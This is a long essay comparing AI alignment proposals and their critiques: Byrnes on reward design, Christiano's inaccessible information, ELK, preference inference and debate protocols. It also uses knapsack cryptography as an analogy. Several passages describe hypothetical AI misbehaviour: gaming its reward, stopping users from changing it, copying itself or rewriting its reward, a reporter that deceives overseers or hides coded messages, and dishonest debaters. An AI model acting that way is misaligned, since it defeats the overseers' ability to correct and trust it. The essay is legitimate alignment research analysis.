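This general reason shows that an AI could cheat, but not that cheating would earn it more reward. An AI that can only send the user text messages can't attach anything to a paint shaker, and good advice may be its best way to earn reward. Byrnes is talking about future AIs that can plan better than people and act in the world, so he can reasonably assume that they will find some way to cheat. His argument is much weaker for less capable AIs.

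Even if every fixed reward is dangerous, that also doesn't imply that a system that keeps changing the reward is dangerous. On a winding road, holding the steering wheel in any fixed position eventually puts the car in a ditch, but a driver who keeps turning the wheel can get home safely. The AI Silver describes, which changes course when people become distressed, is a bit like that driver.

Byrnes can fill the gap with his argument about debugging. The user has to keep control of the reward to correct it, and an AI that wants today's reward has a reason to stop the user from pressing "bad" and changing it. If the AI instead learns to care about the button presses themselves, it has a reason to make the user press "good". Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that their system could be viewed as having human feedback as its single overall reward, and Byrnes objects to that version on these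 grounds. So the case against the two-level system depends on whether the AI could get control of the buttons, which the snake pit example alone doesn't establish.

An easy way to make the AI less dangerous would be to reward it only for improving the user's fitness over the next hour, which leaves it little time to take over the world. Byrnes agrees that this might remove the motive to seek power, but the AI would also lose its ability to make good long-term plans, which Silver and Sutton present as one of the AI's main attractions. He notes that some of Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind were studying a method called MONA because they considered it dangerous for an AI to carry out effective plans that people don't understand. The short-term version is a reasonable candidate for a safer scheme, but it isn't the one Silver and Sutton proposed.

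Silver and Sutton say in their chapter that they are sketching one approach that "may" work and that other approaches may be possible, so breaking Byrnes's version doesn't refute their general idea. Byrnes thinks that a suitable reward function probably exists. He objects to their presenting the powerful AI they describe as an exciting opportunity when nobody has found that function.

### What code doesn't tell you

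A critic can learn from the reward's pseudocode what the AI will earn points for, but not what it will end up wanting. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids a very addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would produce a large reward in the brain's built-in system, but the person has learned to think of it as bad, so they never take it. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and Byrnes compares this to editing their own reward function.

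An AI could depart from its reward function in the same way. The fitness coach might come to care about the user's health, because that usually went together with reward in training, and leave the paint shaker alone. Or it might care about something worse than a high score. Byrnes accepts that errors in the reward and errors in what the AI learns from it could cancel out, but he thinks this is unlikely and says that Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect it. Further training can correct many mistakes after the AI has acted on them, but it is too late if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere or rewritten the reward.

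In a simple enough setting, the code for the reward function is a very good guide to what a program will learn to do. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, got +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Byrnes points out that swapping the two numbers would produce a program that gets better at losing. This prediction works because the program can raise its score only by playing. The reward function becomes a worse guide to an AI's behavior as the AI becomes able to do more.

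Even complete pseudocode may not settle the main disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues' four-step method is precise enough to program, but people still disagree about whether it would be safe for an AI much smarter than its judges.

One commenter on *My research methodology* describes a demand that the proposer argue that the scheme won't fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true and don't rely on words like "good". This demand comes closer to what is missing. A proposer could hardly write such an argument without knowing what the program does, but could easily write the program without having the argument.

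### Ideas that aren't ready for code

If researchers dropped every idea they couldn't yet program, they would lose some good ones. Christiano recalls that ten years earlier he had felt almost hopeless about alignment. He became more optimistic as he thought of judging an AI's actions instead of their outcomes, and then of using AI assistants to help people judge. Nobody could have written much code for these ideas when he first had them, yet they led to iterated amplification and to the experiments of 2018. But every scheme they led to has known problems, so a critic may think his example supports requiring pseudocode.

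*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a more recent example. It describes about 15 months in which the "matching sampling principle" and similar ideas produced many concrete technical problems, and progress on those problems then made the broader aims clearer. This suggests that a clear program can come out of an idea that began as philosophy, though it is a researcher's account of their own group's work, and defining the problems well doesn't mean ARC has solved them.

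Byrnes doesn't have the pseudocode either. In 2025, after years of full-time work on the problem, he said that neither he nor anyone else had a good plan. Part of his research is about how the human brain makes people care about each other. In a comment under his 2023 critique, he guessed that the brain's counterpart of LeCun's module would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, and that nobody knew what those lines were. A rule against working on a scheme without pseudocode would stop his own research.

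He would presumably say that he isn't claiming to have solved the problem. He admits he proposes flawed plans all the time, and he wants more people to do this kind of work. In his December 2025 essay, he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. On this view, a proposer doesn't need code yet, but shouldn't tell people the AI will be controllable without it.

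### A reward written in English

The demand for pseudocode fits some modern training methods badly. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that the reward for a language model may come from a written specification or a "constitution", which another language model reads and applies. The pseudocode for this could be a single line:

```
reward = judge_model(document, conversation)
```

An ordinary engineer can write that, so the scheme passes the test in the 2021 comment. But a critic can learn almost nothing from the line, because the important choices are in the document and in whatever the judge learned during its own training.

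In his critique of Silver and Sutton, Byrnes says that programmers write a reward function in source code, not natural language. This is less true when the reward function uses a judge that reads English. Byrnes does allow for a reward function that contains another learning program, but he thinks this would change how an AI cheats, not stop it from cheating.

The fitness coach example suggests that he is partly right. Suppose the document tells the AI to help the user get fit honestly and without harming them. A judge that can read would probably object to death threats and secret sedatives even if nobody had listed them, so the programmer would need far fewer patches. But if the judge sees only the AI's favorable report, it will give the paint shaker the top score. A critic would have to know what the judge sees to find that failure, and the proposer can explain that in plain English.

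## Can a critic break a whole family of schemes at once?

A proposer can answer counterexamples with "a better version would escape" for a long time, unless the critic finds a family-level break, which also covers versions nobody has written yet. But the critic must say exactly which property the broken versions share, and the proposer can then look for a version without it. Cryptographers had an argument of this kind in the 1980s, which shows both how strong such a break can be and how a version can escape it.

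### Hiding a message in a sum

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a way to send secret messages that uses the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list of whole numbers, called weights, add up to a given total. This is easy with four weights, but with 100 the fastest general method takes roughly a million billion steps, as Odlyzko explains in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*.

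The receiver publishes a list of weights. The sender writes a message in 0s and 1s, adds up the weights whose positions match the 1s, and sends the total. An eavesdropper has to solve a knapsack problem to recover the message, but so does the receiver, unless she has a shortcut.

Merkle and Hellman's shortcut was to start with an easy list, such as 2, 3, 7 and 14, in which each weight is bigger than all the earlier ones put together. To split up 23, the receiver takes out 14, then 7, then 2. She can't publish this list, because an eavesdropper could do the same. So she multiplies each weight by a secret number, divides by another secret number, and publishes only the remainders. If the secret numbers are 12 and 31, the published weights are 24, 5, 22 and 13. A message then travels like this:

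1. The sender turns 1011 into 24 + 22 + 13 = 59.
2. The receiver multiplies 59 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 12, and divides by 31. The remainder is 23.
3. Since 23 = 2 + 7 + 14, the message is 1011.

The real system used about 100 weights and could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its best-known rival. Experts were suspicious of it from the start, and in the spring of 1982 Adi Shamir announced a fast attack.

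Shamir's attack uses a pattern that the disguise leaves in the published weights. In the example, the fractions 10/24, 2/5, 9/22 and 5/13 are fairly close to 13/31. Each bottom number is a published weight, and the top number is how many whole times 31 goes into that weight after the receiver multiplies it by 13. With weights 60 digits long, the match is far too close to be a coincidence, so an attacker can search for top numbers that produce it. The attacker doesn't need the original secret numbers, because any pair that turns the published weights back into an easy list works. Lagarias later proved that one form of the attack breaks nearly all such systems when the number of weights is large.

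The obvious repair is to disguise the weights several times, with new secret numbers each time. Merkle and Hellman's scheme already had a version that did this, and Ernest Brickell broke it in 1984. Other designers tried other disguises. In *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem*, Odlyzko (1984) broke simple forms of a variant that multiplies weights instead of adding them. If these had been the only attacks, a proposer could have kept claiming that a better disguise would resist attack.

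### An attack that ignores the disguise

Brickell, and separately Lagarias and Odlyzko, also found attacks that work however the designer produced the weights. Here is the Lagarias and Odlyzko attack on the message above. The attacker writes down a row for each published weight and one for the total:

```
1   0   0   0   −24
0   1   0   0    −5
0   0   1   0   −22
0   0   0   1   −13
0   0   0   0    59
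```

Adding the rows for 24, 22, 13 and 59 gives 1 0 1 1 0, which is the message followed by a zero. When the weights are very large, almost every other combination of rows contains a large number. So the attacker looks for the combination with the smallest entries, without needing to know 12, 31 or the easy list. Chor and Rivest, in *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem* (1985), considered this the attack's most interesting feature, since it might apply to any knapsack system.

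It does require the weights to be large compared with how many there are. Cryptographers measure this by the density:

density = number of weights / number of bits in each weight

Merkle and Hellman's system had about 100 weights of about 200 bits, so its density was about 0.5. Lagarias and Odlyzko showed that an attacker who can always find the smallest combination can solve most knapsacks with a density below 0.6463. In a mailing-list post signed "bal" (1993), a co-author of a later attack gave an improved limit of about 0.9408. Adding another layer of disguise doesn't help, because it tends to make the weights larger, which lowers the density.

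The critics had to state two conditions, that the density is low and that the attacker can find the smallest combination. Nobody had a fast method that was certain to find it, but existing methods did much better in practice than they were guaranteed to, and Odlyzko thought it prudent to assume that attackers would succeed. The proof covers only weights picked at random, not disguised ones, though Odlyzko gave reasons to expect the attack to work at least as well on those.

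A designer can escape by raising the density, but not by much, because above a density of 1 two messages can have the same total, and the receiver can't tell which one the sender meant. Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest found a way around this in 1984. One of their suggested settings had 197 weights of about 183 bits, a density of 1.08, and every message used exactly 24 weights, counting repeats. This restriction, with a careful choice of weights, keeps the totals distinct. When Odlyzko wrote his survey, theirs was one of the few knapsack systems that had resisted every attack. Serge Vaudenay broke it for the suggested settings in 1998, with an attack specific to its design.

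A critic who announced in 1985 that all knapsack encryption was broken would have claimed too much, and Chor and Rivest could have objected, but the critic could have defended the same claim about every low-density system. Anyone can calculate a system's density from its published weights, so nobody had to argue about what the designer meant. The attack also didn't have to succeed every time, because a method that often works is enough to call a system's security into question, as the course page *Breaking Knapsack Cryptosystems* notes.

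### Knowledge that nobody can check

Critics of alignment schemes can rarely point to a number like density, but in 2020 Paul Christiano argued against a whole group of schemes, including his own iterated amplification. The group also includes debate, in which two AIs argue about an answer and a person picks the winner, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge what another AI has done. His argument applies regardless of how long people work, how many assistants they have and how the assistants divide up a question, all of which these schemes leave open.

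Christiano proposed that some of what an AI learns is "inaccessible". According to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if an AI trained on something they can check will provide it as well. For example, people can check predictions about tomorrow, and an AI trained on those might also make good predictions about next month. People can also check what Alice says, but an AI that predicts her words by modelling her thoughts won't automatically reveal those thoughts.

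*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world where people have machine learning but haven't discovered Newton's laws. They could train a network to predict where the planets will be, and it might be extremely accurate without anyone learning about gravity from it.

*My research methodology* turns this into a failure story for amplification and its relatives:

1. Training searches through a vast number of possible models of the world and finds one that predicts videos well.
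2. The model also predicts things the cameras don't show, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are valuable and nothing else can replace them.
3. The search was much bigger than anything the AI can do while it answers a question, and the AI can't remember all the intermediate steps. So nobody can divide the search into pieces for assistants or debaters.
4. A developer who won't rely on the model can't compete with those who do. A developer who does rely on it can't tell whether a plan that looks good on camera includes a hidden computer that hacks the camera.

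The argument covers any scheme in which people learn what is true only from work that helpers can do piece by piece. It still applies if each worker gets a month instead of a day, or if there are a thousand more assistants, unless the developer has the resources to repeat the whole search. It is therefore a much better reply than the complaint about one-day workers to the objection that a better version would escape. No one could accuse Christiano of attacking a straw version, since he had invented one of the schemes himself.

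A proposer can still reject a step. They could argue that every important thing an AI knows comes with an argument people can follow, or that a developer can manage well enough with things that are easy to measure. Christiano was sceptical of both. He compared the second possibility to a company that makes every decision using quick tests of things it can easily measure. The company would neglect its code, use up its customers' goodwill and struggle to hire anyone, because none of this shows up in the tests. The comparison is persuasive about companies, but neither it nor the rest of the argument establishes how much of a future AI's knowledge will be inaccessible.

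Imitative generalization is another way to escape, which changes step 1 to a search for models that people can understand. It reached only the outline stage, and its most obvious versions fail in Christiano's story about atoms.

Christiano called the argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance that somebody could find a solution through one of its gaps. He likes to write out a proof that a problem has no solution and then look for the fatal hole. He had argued only that iterated amplification would eventually be insufficient on its own, and in the meantime he still considered it by far the best concrete strategy to develop.

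### Two reporters that pass the same test

Christiano and colleagues made the problem more concrete in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. A part of the AI called the predictor predicts what the camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. People look at the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they judge best.

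Some plans put a fake diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the diamond is fake. So the developer adds a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

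The developer wants a direct translator, which finds the answer in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. But training might produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
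| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can reliably label only the cases in the top two rows, and the two reporters score the same on those. If someone labels a perfect fake "yes" by mistake, the human simulator scores better because it makes the same mistake.

A proposer will ask for better labels, which could come from the person who planned the theft, since they know what trick they used. Suppose the vault's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the thief used number 9. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would miss it and fail the test, but one that imitates a viewer thorough enough to check all 100 would pass and still miss a trick that no person could think of.

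The developer could also use AI assistants to teach people about tricks they would never have thought of. But training an AI to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain it. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with an AI that can explain to people why each protein folds as it does. If explanations require more resources than the developer has, the predictor will contain some knowledge that even the best-informed person lacks, and a reporter can pass every test by simulating that person.

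The report leaves open "a huge number of details" about how to train the assistants, because its authors believe the counterexample applies to all of them. They even assume that amplification and debate work as well as possible. A critic can fairly be vague about a detail when the failure doesn't depend on it. The argument covers every scheme that scores only the reporter's answers, as long as people lack the resources to understand everything the predictor does.

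A scheme can avoid a family-wide break by also scoring how the reporter reaches its answers. For instance, a direct translator relies on where a particular predictor stores its information about diamonds, so it would give nonsensical answers if connected to a different predictor. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it would work with many predictors. The developer could therefore penalize reporters that work with too many predictors.

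Breaker's reply is a human simulator that first checks which predictor it is connected to and gives nonsense answers if that predictor is the wrong one. The check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation built from a few simple physical laws might. But the reply needs an assumption about predictors that the original counterexample didn't, and the critic has to assume more as the proposer moves further from the original family.

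### How the contest judged 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a prize contest for ELK strategies in early 2022. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 on offer.

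ARC sorted about 90% of the proposals into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. These are some of the families:

| Proposal | Counterexample | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | The reporter picks at random among stories that fit the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalize a reporter if another AI could use it to predict people's beliefs | The reporter scrambles its simulation so that nothing else can use it | Honourable mention |
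| Reward answers that help another AI | The reporter hides a code in its answers | Prize |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's state changes only slightly | The predictor stores sentences, and adding "not" to one changes everything | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor starts to use a new way of thinking, and simulating people is the easiest way to handle it | Prize |

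The most popular winning idea, under which ARC lists 16 entries, was to reward answers that help another AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state. The hope is that true answers are the most useful ones. But a reporter could encode information for the other AI in its choice of words, while telling people only what they would believe anyway.

Some entrants prevented this by restricting how the reporter could phrase its answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. The reporter could then hide its code in answers about things people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A developer can avoid asking about the moon, but some uncertain questions matter, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. ARC thought this counterexample required a substantial extra assumption, so it gave these entries prizes. Entries that the simpler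 code defeated got only honourable mentions. The awards therefore roughly measure how much more the critic had to assume.

The Alignment Research Center didn't require entrants to its contest to write pseudocode, and some ideas were still rough. It invited people to send an outline before they entered, and promised to tell them whether the outline qualified, needed to be clearer or was too hard to understand. When it judged the entries, it often grouped similar versions of an idea and looked for a problem they shared. If the versions failed in different ways, it described each failure.

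Several people suggested penalizing a reporter for using too many parts of the predictor. The reporter could choose the parts, the designer could fix them in advance, or the developer could pick them at random, and many entries mixed these approaches. ARC found a counterexample for each approach. One had the same structure as a counterexample ARC had already published but wasn't technically the same, so it was unclear whether an entry it defeated deserved a prize. Most of these entries had other features that required a more complicated counterexample, so the judges didn't have to settle that question for those entries. The judges admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

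This is a reasonable way to treat a vague proposal, because the critic has to address every plausible reading, not just the weakest. It doesn't show that every reading fails. Most entrants had arrived at ideas ARC had already considered, so the 197 proposals represented far fewer than 197 independent attempts.

Some ways around the counterexamples also remained open. ARC wasn't sure that its counterexample to compressing the predictor's state was computationally feasible. In its 2021 report, it couldn't rule out a cleverly chosen set of training questions on which simulating people takes longer than translating, so that a penalty on slow answers would favour the translator. ARC later published a paper about formalizing the "presumption of independence", which it called an open problem central to its approach to ELK. The paper gave researchers a new direction, but not yet a training strategy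 that anyone could check against the counterexamples.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

A critic with a theorem can be more definite. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that watches a person and tries to work out what they want, as the robot in an assistance game does. They describe the person with three things:

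- The policy π is what the person does in every situation.
- The reward function R is what the person wants, written as a score for each action in each situation.
- The planner p is how the person turns wants into actions, including all their mistakes and biases.

An explanation of the person is a pair (p, R) in which the planner p turns the reward function R into the person's policy π, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the machine's task as easy as possible by giving it perfect knowledge of π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, which means that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

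To prove this, let p be a planner that ignores what the person wants, so that it produces the right behaviour, π, for every R.

For example, a machine that watches a smoker could explain everything she does in any of these ways:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| Exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| The opposite of everything she does | She always picks the worst action |
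| To stay healthy, though she also enjoys cigarettes | Badly when she has a craving |

Most people would choose the explanation at the bottom. More observation won't lead the machine to it, because the machine can already predict everything she would do, and all four explanations fit that behaviour. Asking her doesn't settle it either, because her answer is more behaviour. Someone who always acts against her own wishes would say that she wants to quit when she doesn't want to.

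The proposer can reply that the machine should prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Scientists do this all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data. The main result of the paper is that it doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Write p_π for the planner that always produces π, and 0 for wanting nothing. For every explanation (p, R) that fits the behaviour,

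K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. Given a program for the correct explanation, a programmer can add a line that runs it to get π, and another that wraps π up as the behaviour of somebody who wants nothing. So this silly explanation is never more than a few lines longer than the sensible one. The same goes for the explanations in which the smoker acts perfectly or always picks the worst action.

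There is also an explanation in which the person's wants are reversed. Define −p as the planner that does whatever p would do if the person wanted the opposite. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

This adds only two minus signs to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person values from its exact opposite. A machine that acts on the wrong one could do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

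They also believe that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones, so a machine using Occam's razor would favor the silly ones. A full explanation of a person would have to specify the size of every bias the person has. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is plausible, but they don't prove the claim and call it a conjecture.

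The theorems apply to every method that relies only on behaviour and simplicity, including methods nobody has invented yet, however powerful the computer that runs them. They assume a reasonable programming language, and a proposer can reject that assumption. For example, someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation, which would make that explanation the simplest. But they would already have to know the sensible explanation to design the language.

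A better reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend, is to let the machine assume something about how people plan. They call such beliefs normative assumptions and point out that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Since the theorem also applies to humans, people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

Developers had already built schemes that escape this way. The formula in the 2017 human-feedback experiments assumes that a person is more likely to choose a clip the more they prefer it. That rules out a person who always picks what they like least, so the reward model can't learn everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann think assumptions of this kind are too strong, because people's mistakes aren't just random. They see promise in a method that starts with such an assumption and then adjusts it to fit somebody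 who makes systematic mistakes, but they leave finding the smallest sufficient set of assumptions to future work.

A critic can therefore use the theorem against a scheme that has hardly any details, by asking what the machine will assume about people's mistakes. If the answer is "nothing", the scheme fails whatever its other details are. If the proposer names an assumption, the critic can look for people who don't fit it.

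## What does a scheme gain from being made precise?

Debate, in which two AIs argue and a person picks the winner, shows how a scheme changes as its proposers state more of its assumptions. It began in 2018 as a short list of rules and a hopeful claim about lying, and researchers have since turned it into theorems with explicit conditions.

### The 2018 rules

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the game roughly like this:

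1. Two AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

For example, suppose a judge asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches, because each argues only the point it expects to decide the debate.

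A short debate can therefore settle a very large question. Suppose Alice claims there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob points to a half where her count is wrong. She then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

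Irving and colleagues proved that perfectly played debates can solve any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes this kind of counting and perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. Their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. For real AIs and human judges, they relied on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they thought only experiments could show where it holds.

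"AI Safety via Debate" tested its scheme on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% with debate when the liar had to name a digit at the start. Without that rule, the judge was right only 74.4% of the time, so about half of the improvement came from a rule that a looser description could easily have left out.

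The proposers acknowledged several things that might go wrong. People might believe whichever debater already agrees with them, or fail to follow a debate about unfamiliar ideas. Training might go in circles, with the AIs learning to be honest, forgetting how to catch lies and then learning to lie again. In a debate about a long series of chance events, a liar might choose a plausible outcome at every step and still end up with an extremely unlikely result.

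### An argument with one hidden flaw

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported tests in which people debated physics problems. The judges had to pass a reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would be about something they didn't already know. The dishonest debaters kept finding tricks, and the researchers kept repairing the rules:

| Trick | Repair |
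|---|---|
| Avoid giving a precise answer | Debaters state separate claims, and the next round is about one of them |
| Make true claims that mislead when put together | Debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| Change what a word means later in the debate | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later rounds |
| Return to the same question forever | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next topic |
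| Claim to be 99.99% sure when 98% is right | Score debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, not on how often they win |

The 2018 rules left most of these details open, so a proposer could reasonably have called each repair a better version of the same scheme. But Barnes and Christiano also found a trick, which they called an obfuscated argument, that they couldn't prevent by repairing the rules. Both debaters know the argument has a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it.

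Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees 10 correct steps, as in a sound argument. If the judge initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound, seeing 10 correct steps should raise that to only about 50.3%.

Halving the argument also doesn't help the honest debater find the flaw, because they have to say which half contains it, then which quarter, and so on. If they can only guess, they have to be right about ten times in a row, which happens in roughly 1 in 1,000 debates.

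Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such an argument. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, "if A, then F" is false, and if A is false, "A" is the false claim. So exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

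Encryption provides a more familiar example. Both debaters can run a quick test that proves an enormous number has factors, although nobody can find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some point X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could also break a widely used encryption method.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics problem they were studying, and those were harder to spot. Honest arguments were also long, and one wrong step could ruin them. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of the last step to side with the honest debater.

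This was a much stronger objection than the earlier tricks because it applied however the debaters worded their claims. It also applied to iterated amplification, where a person might split a question into smaller ones that the AI can't answer. But Barnes and Christiano didn't claim to have broken every possible version of debate. They thought people could still trust an argument that was short enough to search, or robust enough to stay correct unless it had many flaws. The next two versions of debate follow these exceptions quite closely.

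### Writing down the whole argument

A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments first. The honest debater could then quote any passage that had no support. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves theorems about a similar arrangement. In the simplest version, one AI writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the judge's work doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The opponent can search every step of a 1,000-step argument because it is fast and each step is simple enough to check.

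Their theorems assume that a person could check the whole argument, given enough time, and that the AIs can predict very accurately how people would judge each step. Under these assumptions, the honest AI needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and it wins even against a dishonest AI with unlimited computing power. This removes the most unrealistic assumption from 2018, that the honest AI needs unlimited computing power too.

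Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements on which people disagree. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the other AI objects, the developer asks people about the study and checks whether the share who see the flaw is close to three quarters.

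This version also assumes that small changes in people's judgements have only a limited effect on the final answer. If changing every judgement's probability by up to δ can change the answer's probability by at most Kδ, the amount of human judgement needed depends on K but not on the length of the argument. That amount can still be very large. When K is 1, the protocol as written needs about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. "A constant amount of human judgement" sounds like far fewer, though the researchers probably chose numbers that made the proof easy, and their computer-checked version uses different ones.

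The main drawback is that the AI must write everything down. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives the example of an AI programmer, which would have to document how every piece of its code works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The 2018 rules were attractive because they let debaters skip nearly all of this and go straight to the point in dispute.

Making the problem precise also let other people work on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used two competing AIs partly because the main theorems about checking a single untrusted computer fail when the computation depends on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols for the same kind of computation with only one AI, so some problems may not need a debate.

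### Making the liar find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting arguments into pieces but gave the debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Each round goes roughly like this:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true.
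3. Alice picks one of Bob's estimates and says whether it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They continue with that claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

If Alice names the right direction, she earns more the further off Bob's estimate is. Bob's estimates must also be consistent from one round to the next.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps, arranged as ten claims that each rest on ten more, which each rest on another ten. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but doesn't know where the flaw is, so he gives each of the first ten claims a 90% chance of being true. He says 99% in the next round and 99.9% in the last. If Alice says that the last estimate is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

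Under the old rules, Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw. Under the new rules, Alice can exploit the flaw only if she knows where Bob's estimates are wrong, and in an obfuscated argument neither of them knows.

But Bob can use the same estimates against an honest argument. If all 1,000 steps are true and Bob says 99.9% for each, Alice knows that every estimate is too low, but she can prove only a tiny error. So the scheme needs a new assumption, called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing.

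For example, suppose a conclusion rests on ten true claims, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all ten, it could change up to 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. If any six are enough, the conclusion could change only if at least five were wrong, which can happen at most 2% of the time, so ρ is 2.

Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With three rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if every claim is essential, which is no better than picking steps at random. If six claims out of ten are always enough, it is about 8. The new rules help a great deal with arguments that have more evidence than they need, such as a medical conclusion supported by many studies. They help much less with a mathematical proof, where one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof. The researchers suggest that a computer could check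 the mathematical parts separately.

If an argument isn't stable, Alice may lose even though she is right, which makes the scheme less useful. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice still holds, because it doesn't depend on stability. But it holds only on average, so the judge can reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors found the error and corrected the definition. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie was too vague to contain a comparable mistake that someone could find.

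The three versions compare like this:

| Version | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 rules | The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly | Debate can solve any problem in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The AI can write out the whole argument, and both AIs can predict people's judgements | The honest AI has the advantage over any liar, and the judge's work doesn't grow with the argument |
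| Prover-estimator debate | The honest prover can answer the smaller claims, and the argument is stable | The honest prover comes out ahead, and a dishonest one gains little on average even without stability |

### From the theorem to a trained AI

A proof that Bob has a good strategy doesn't mean that training will find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody can run this procedure, because finding the true answers would take far too much computation. The proof shows that a reasonably small program for Bob exists, but a developer would have to find it some other way.

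The proof's bound on the program's size also grows quickly with the number of claims in each round. Going from two claims to ten multiplies it by about 84 million if everything else stays the same. A real estimator may need much less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

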